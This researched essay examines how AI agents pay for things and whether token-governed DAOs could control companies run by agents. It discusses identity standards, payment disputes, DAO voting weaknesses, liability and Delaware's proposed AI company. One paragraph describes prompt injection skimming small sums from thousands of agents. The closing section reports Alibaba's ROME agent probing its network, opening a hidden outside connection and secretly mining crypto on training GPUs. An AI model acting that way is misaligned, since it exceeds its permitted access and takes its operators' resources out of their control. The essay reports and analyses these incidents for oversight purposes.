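Sellers might admit more agents if they could tell who was behind them. *How Will My Agent Pay for Things?* (da Costa, Strange and colleagues, May 2025) found no agreed way for a seller to recognize an agent or learn its spending limits, and called the missing check "know your agent", by analogy with "know your customer" (KYC). Amir Sarhangi, who runs the agent payments company Skyfire, goes further in Citi's interview *The future of AI agents and payment networks*, saying that agent payments are impossible without agent identity. The x402 figures count against this as a general rule, since a seller of one-cent data can accept the payment without checking who sent it. Sarhangi's claim is much more plausible for a bank or a large shop.

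The AP2 proposal shows that a user authorized a purchase, but not who the agent is. Eco says Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding a signed identity to its web requests. Meta is working with Sierra, a customer service company, on a standard nicknamed "Poppy" that covers both how an agent identifies itself and how it gets its user's permission.

ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, gives each agent an entry in a public registry on a blockchain. Other registries hold customer feedback and the results of independent checks on the agent's work. This lets a seller confirm that it is dealing with the agent that earned a good record. But the entry need not name a person, and an operator whose agent has bad reviews can register a new agent. The Clifford Chance notes describe a similar problem with wallets, since a program can create millions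 of them in seconds.

The Boston company Proof ties the agent to a person. Its protocol, x401, lets a website require evidence of whom an agent represents, and Proof checks that evidence against a government ID and a biometric signature. This answers Amazon's complaint more directly than ERC-8004 does, but it brings back the identity check that wallets were supposed to avoid.

The 2023 essay under Samani's name also favored real identities. It proposed its registry of keys as a remedy for faked photographs and videos, and didn't apply the idea to agents. The essay argues that a signature alone is not enough, because others must know whose key it is before they can punish someone for signing a fake. The details may be ChatGPT's rather than Samani's, but the proposal depends on knowing who holds each key, while Armstrong sees the lack of that requirement as the wallet's main advantage.

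Some participants at the roundtable dismissed the idea that agents need a new kind of identity as a red herring, because agents are software that somebody runs. One expected the issue to depend ultimately on who owns the hardware.

### When a payment goes wrong

A cardholder can dispute a charge, and if the bank agrees, it takes the money back from the seller. After a blockchain confirms a transfer, the sender usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens, typically at the request of a court or the police, but it doesn't settle ordinary disputes between buyers and sellers.

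In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a meme token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. A user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent sent him all its meme tokens.

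The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transferred tokens at $441,000 and says the agent misread a request for a small donation. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives the same value but links the error to a reset of the agent's session. ForkLog's figure is only about $250,000. Either sum overstates what Pash lost, because the tokens had been a gift and selling so much of a meme token at once would probably have lowered its price. A card might not have protected him either, since card disputes mainly cover fraud and undelivered goods, and his own agent had made this payment.

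American law is unsettled even for ordinary bank accounts. Klungness and colleagues explain that federal rules protect consumers against "unauthorized" electronic transfers. Regulators have not said whether a customer who gives an agent access has authorized everything it does, including payments that go against the customer's instructions. Nobody has extended these protections to crypto payments.

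Dimon says customers who let an outside agent into their accounts are responsible for that decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent places more responsibility on developers, and told Congress in September 2026 that AI labs should not be immune from liability. 财联社 notes that no federal law fully divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents and users. In another article, FinTech Weekly (2026) criticizes Armstrong's argument for ignoring what happens when things go wrong at scale.

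Advocates reply that code can prevent many losses. Haas told the Federal Reserve conference that an owner can program a wallet with spending limits and a list of approved addresses. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes similar limits in Coinbase's wallets for agents. Either control could have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer. But an agent restricted to approved sellers can't buy from strangers, which is where blockchains have their greatest cost advantage over cards.

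Spending caps have a different weakness. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick any agent that reads it. The Clifford Chance notes warn that one such attack could work on thousands of agents at once. An attack that took $50 from each of 10,000 agents would collect $500,000 without exceeding any agent's $50 cap.

Another reply is escrow, in which a program on the blockchain holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. This could work well for a data file, because the program can check the file's hash against the one the seller promised. It is harder for a hotel room. "Blockchains do not know what is happening in the real world," as the 2023 essay put it in a passage on machine learning, so someone has to tell the program whether the room was as advertised. That person or company would do much the same work as a bank that handles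 card disputes, and would probably want a fee for it.

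## Companies run by AI agents, and who controls them

Samani's most developed statement about agents concerns running companies, not making payments. He described what he called the zero-employee company in two paragraphs of Multicoin Capital's *Frontier Ideas For 2025*, in which the firm's investors wrote about the ideas that excited them most in January 2025.

### Samani's proposal

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem in steps before they answer. Samani thought they were bringing AI to the point where it could plan, act and correct itself, which would let agents do every task in a business. He expected that people would still have to guide the agents, because an AI would make mistakes and would probably exceed its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A company's contracts, emails and accounts can easily exceed that limit, and an agent that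 has lost track of a contract may break it.

Samani expected the need for guidance to shrink as AIs "continue to improve self-correction and expand context windows". Jakobson's article for The Defiant, *Zero-employee AI Companies are Coming in 2025*, misquotes the end of this sentence as "probably exceed their context windows". The misquoted version gives a weakness, exceeding the context window, as a reason agents will need less help.

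Samani thought a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, would probably govern such a company. A DAO's token holders vote on its decisions and spending through a blockchain. He also expected crypto markets to fund "ambitious attempts".

In an email to The Defiant, he explained his reasons. "No AI is going to be perfectly autonomous," he wrote. An AI would need guidance on strategy and on getting things done, such as hiring a construction company to build a house. People would also have to watch how it spent its limited money, and a DAO could do this. Selling the DAO's tokens also "allows for easy capital formation". He wanted the board of directors to be separate from the people who give the AI detailed guidance.

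An ordinary board can also watch spending, so the main argument for a DAO is fundraising. Samani is not known to have returned to the proposal since he lost faith in web3.

### Sengupta's version, in which people work for the agent

On 30 January 2025 his colleague Sengupta developed the idea into a plan, with cancer drugs as one example:

1. People raise money by selling tokens. They give the agent a broad objective and some guardrails, and hand it control of the money.
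2. The agent decides how to divide the money among computing, manufacturing and clinical trials. It offers people bounties for jobs it can't do, such as running laboratory experiments.
3. When it gets stuck, it asks a board of directors for advice, for instance on whether to change its research method.
4. As it improves, it needs people only to keep it true to its original objective.

Sengupta thought the most compelling zero-employee companies would work on open problems like this one. Agents behave unpredictably. That is a problem in customer support, where the right answer is known, but it may help in research, where nobody knows the answer yet.

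His essay compares agents with chess programs. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a well-prepared person with a computer could outplay the strongest programs. The programs then improved so much that human advice now mostly introduces errors. If agents improve in the same way, a board's advice on research will eventually make it worse.

Sengupta still wants people to keep "strong ownership and governance rights", so that agents remain extensions of human intent and don't develop their own objectives. But in his first step the agent receives the money, and he doesn't explain how the owners would get it back. He says he would like to invest in products that provide checks and balances, but doesn't describe any. He also expects agents to "exploit labor markets", so the people who take the bounties might need protection as well as the backers.

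### The forecasts in December 2026

Samani expected the first attempts at companies run by AI agents in 2025 and the first "mildly successful" ones in 2026. Sengupta gave amounts and a 24-month period ending on 30 January 2027.

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samani: first attempts | 2025 | Correct |
| Samani: first mild successes | 2026 | Arguably correct, but without DAOs or tokens |
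| Sengupta: a token-governed agent raises over $1 billion | January 2027 | No known case |
| Sengupta: that agent pays people over $100 million | January 2027 | No known case |
| Sengupta: a new kind of token separates ownership through capital from ownership through labor | January 2027 | No known case |

The first forecast was easy to meet. A January 2025 copy of elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* already advertises "the first DAO led by AI agents", with more than $25 million under management. Its answer to a question about investment areas is "Memes, for now." In December 2025 the General Intelligence Company raised $8.7 million to build software that would let one person run a fully automated company (Bowden, 2025, *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*).

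The best evidence for a mild success in 2026 is Stanciuc (2026), *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, which describes a network of agents that runs three small online businesses. Monthly revenue at one has risen 127.7% since Skyfall bought it, another is down 3%, and the third is too new to judge. Skyfall supplied the figures, which cover revenue, not profit.

Steve-001 fits Samani's description quite well, including in the mistakes it makes. During a website update, two agents, one of which lacked the access needed to make the change, kept passing the task back and forth. The network eventually rewrote its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disagreements. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

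An agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Luna also hires employees. This makes the shop closer to Sengupta's idea of people working for an agent than to a company with no staff.

The crypto half of Samani's proposal has fared worse. Skyfall bought its businesses itself, and a venture capital firm, Union Square Ventures, led the General Intelligence Company's funding round. The elizaOS fund did combine agents with a DAO, but its $25 million is a fortieth of what Sengupta forecast for a single agent. Sengupta described the agent projects of that period as toys that would lead to something larger. With eight weeks left, there is no sign of anything the size he predicted.

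### How fast a DAO can react

Samani did not explain how a DAO would supervise an agent's spending. In a typical DAO it would work roughly like this:

1. Backers buy tokens, and their money goes into a treasury, which a program on the blockchain controls.
2. Someone proposes a payment, such as $20,000 to the agent's wallet for the coming week.
3. Token holders vote, usually with one vote per token.
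4. If the proposal passes, the program sends the money.
5. The agent spends it without asking again.

The vote controls how much money the agent receives, but comes too early to control what the agent buys. Suppose the agent starts wasting money and the holders need three days to vote on stopping it. At one payment a second, it could make 259,200 payments in that time. These would cost only $2,592 at one cent each, but the agent could make a single $20,000 payment just as quickly as a one-cent payment.

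A small allowance limits how much money the agent can waste. If the treasury holds $1 million and releases $20,000 a week, the agent can waste at most $20,000 before the holders next decide. This would suit a business that buys data, but a company developing a drug has to commit to laboratory contracts worth far more than a week's allowance.

The DAO could instead let a few people freeze the agent's wallet immediately. Samani's board or the people guiding the agent from day to day could do this. The token holders would then depend on those people, much as shareholders depend on directors.

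### Who casts the votes

Researchers have mostly found that a few people decide DAO votes. In 17 of the 21 DAOs covered by *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), fewer than ten participants controlled a majority of the voting power. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites a study in which only 20% to 30% of token holders took part in critical votes. If only a quarter of all tokens are used to vote, someone who owns just over an eighth of all tokens can win, unless the rules require a higher turnout.

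In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this centralization to rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. They examined the code of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Of these, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, which keeps tokens in the DAO's own treasury from being used to vote. But in 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

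In 15 DAOs, holders must also lock up their tokens for a time to register. This favors people with a long-term interest but excludes anyone who may need to sell. Many DAOs also let holders delegate their votes. Holders then don't have to follow every proposal, but power becomes concentrated among the delegates.

Low turnout also makes a DAO easier to capture. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) mentions voters who held their tokens for the length of a single proposal. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites an analysis in which, for 14.8% of proposals, the number of tokens traded in the 100 days before the vote exceeded the number of votes needed to win. Someone could therefore buy enough tokens to send an agent's budget to a supplier they own, then sell the tokens.

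Insiders have an advantage even without buying votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of the research, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs which found that, on average, founders, developers and other insiders could decide votes alone in 7.54% of them. It also cites evidence that people who managed proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%. In a company run by an agent, the people who guide it would learn of a failed experiment before the other token holders.

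Some crypto investors share these doubts. In *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, as saying that ten years of DAOs had shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had turned out to happen "almost everywhere else but the [block]chain".

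Yahya still expects founders to design better DAOs. Samani's proposal avoids some problems of direct democracy, because an agent and a board would make most decisions and token holders would vote less often. Few shareholders of ordinary companies follow every decision either. Pahari and colleagues note that DAOs, unlike these companies, have no managers whom the owners trust to decide for them. An agent that runs the business would fill that role, but the token holders would need a way to judge its work.

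Another defender, Simon Hudson, belongs to the DAO behind Botto, an "autonomous AI artist" that has made millions of dollars selling its art as tokens. He concedes that many people have had bad experiences with DAOs but says they are "certainly not" dead. Botto is one of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, and they found that its members had registered about 40% of eligible tokens, more than in most of the others. It is probably the best working example of a DAO overseeing an AI that earns money. But Botto loses little by making a bad picture, whereas a drug company could waste its whole treasury or hurt patients by making a bad decision.

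Some evidence also suggests that investors value votes on a blockchain. *QOC DAO* cites a study by Bellavitis and Momtaz (2024), which found that the market valued DAOs less if they voted off the blockchain and the results were not carried out automatically. The lower price may reflect other weaknesses of those DAOs, and a high price would not prove that the voters control an agent well.

### Who gains from risk

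Even a DAO with full turnout might let an agent take too much risk. Someone who buys $100 of tokens in a company with limited liability can lose $100 at most, but has no ceiling on gains. Suppose a treasury holds $1 million and the agent has a choice between two projects:

- The safe project turns the $1 million into $1.1 million.
- The risky project has a 10% chance of producing $15 million. Otherwise it loses everything and does $2 million of damage to people outside the company, who cannot recover it.

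The risky project leaves the token holders with $1.5 million on average, so they do better by choosing it. It also costs outsiders $1.8 million on average, more than the holders receive. Token holders would probably vote for it anyway, because the outsiders own no tokens and so have no vote.

Ordinary shareholders face the same temptation, but lenders often restrict what a company may do, and managers who bankrupt it may lose their careers. An agent has no career to lose, and a company funded by tokens may have no lenders. Sengupta's plan would make the problem worse by favoring projects with "uncertain and unbounded" outcomes. His proposed token could help a little, since it would give votes to workers as well as investors, but people harmed by the project would still have no vote.

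### Someone to sue

The people harmed would have to know whom to sue. Pahari and colleagues list Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands among the places where a DAO can register as a legal entity. If a DAO is unregistered, a court might treat its token holders as partners who are each liable for its debts. An injured person could then sue the token holders, if it were possible to identify them.

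Delaware is considering a different solution, a company that an AI agent legally manages. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, could own property, take on debts and be sued. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately funded, and would be liable for its debts only if they underfunded it, committed fraud through it or willfully broke the law.

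The state would test the idea for 30 months. A committee would admit each AIC, which would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is part of a test and how they can complain. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require the owner to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. Only entities organized under Delaware law could apply. A DAO would therefore have to register in Delaware first, and would need someone who could switch off the agent without waiting for a vote.

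John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without such a law, agents' businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the plan's development, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would administer the test. She has also pointed to the fees AICs would pay the state, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

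Critics object mainly to the protection for owners. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers it too generous and poorly justified, TechSpot reports. According to Jenkins (2026) on TheCorporateCounsel.net, another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether it would work at all. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state plans. Quinn writes that the draft would exempt many of the records AICs submit to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the bill.

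An AIC would give an injured person a specific company to sue, but they could normally collect only what it owned. In the example above, the treasury would have no money to pay the $2 million claim. The rule on adequate funding would help only if it required the owner to cover such losses.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Every control described so far assumes that the agent gets its money from its owners. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training a model called ROME, researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described an agent that found another possible source. The incident reached the press through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

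The researchers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The model could run code and use other tools inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn tokens by running computers that help maintain certain blockchains.

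The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server, but the alerts kept returning across several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had, on its own initiative, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's graphics chips for mining. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

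The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. In response, they added examples of safe behavior to the training data and, according to Axios, tightened the restrictions on the model. They do not report that the agent earned any coins, controlled a wallet or bought anything, and they do not show why it mined. It may have been repeating a pattern from code it had seen, without any plan for the money.

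The incident still shows a limit of control by token vote. Mining needs only computing power, and the network sends the reward to whatever address the miner names, without checking identity. An agent that mined successfully could keep spending after its DAO had cut off its allowance. To stop it, someone would have to control the computers it ran on, which is closer to Delaware's requirement that the owner can terminate the agent. The owners would also have to notice the mining, and in this case the firewall detected a problem before the people training the model did.

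Samani doesn't mention an agent that pursues goals its owners never gave it in his original proposal or his published answers to The Defiant, and he is not known to have discussed misalignment or catastrophic risk from AI elsewhere. The guidance he describes is for an AI that makes mistakes. Sengupta comes closer by worrying about agents that "evolve their own objectives". But he describes the main fear of "AI doomers" as people becoming passive observers, and adds that it isn't clear this could happen. Many people who warn about advanced AI fear something much worse, that it could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale.
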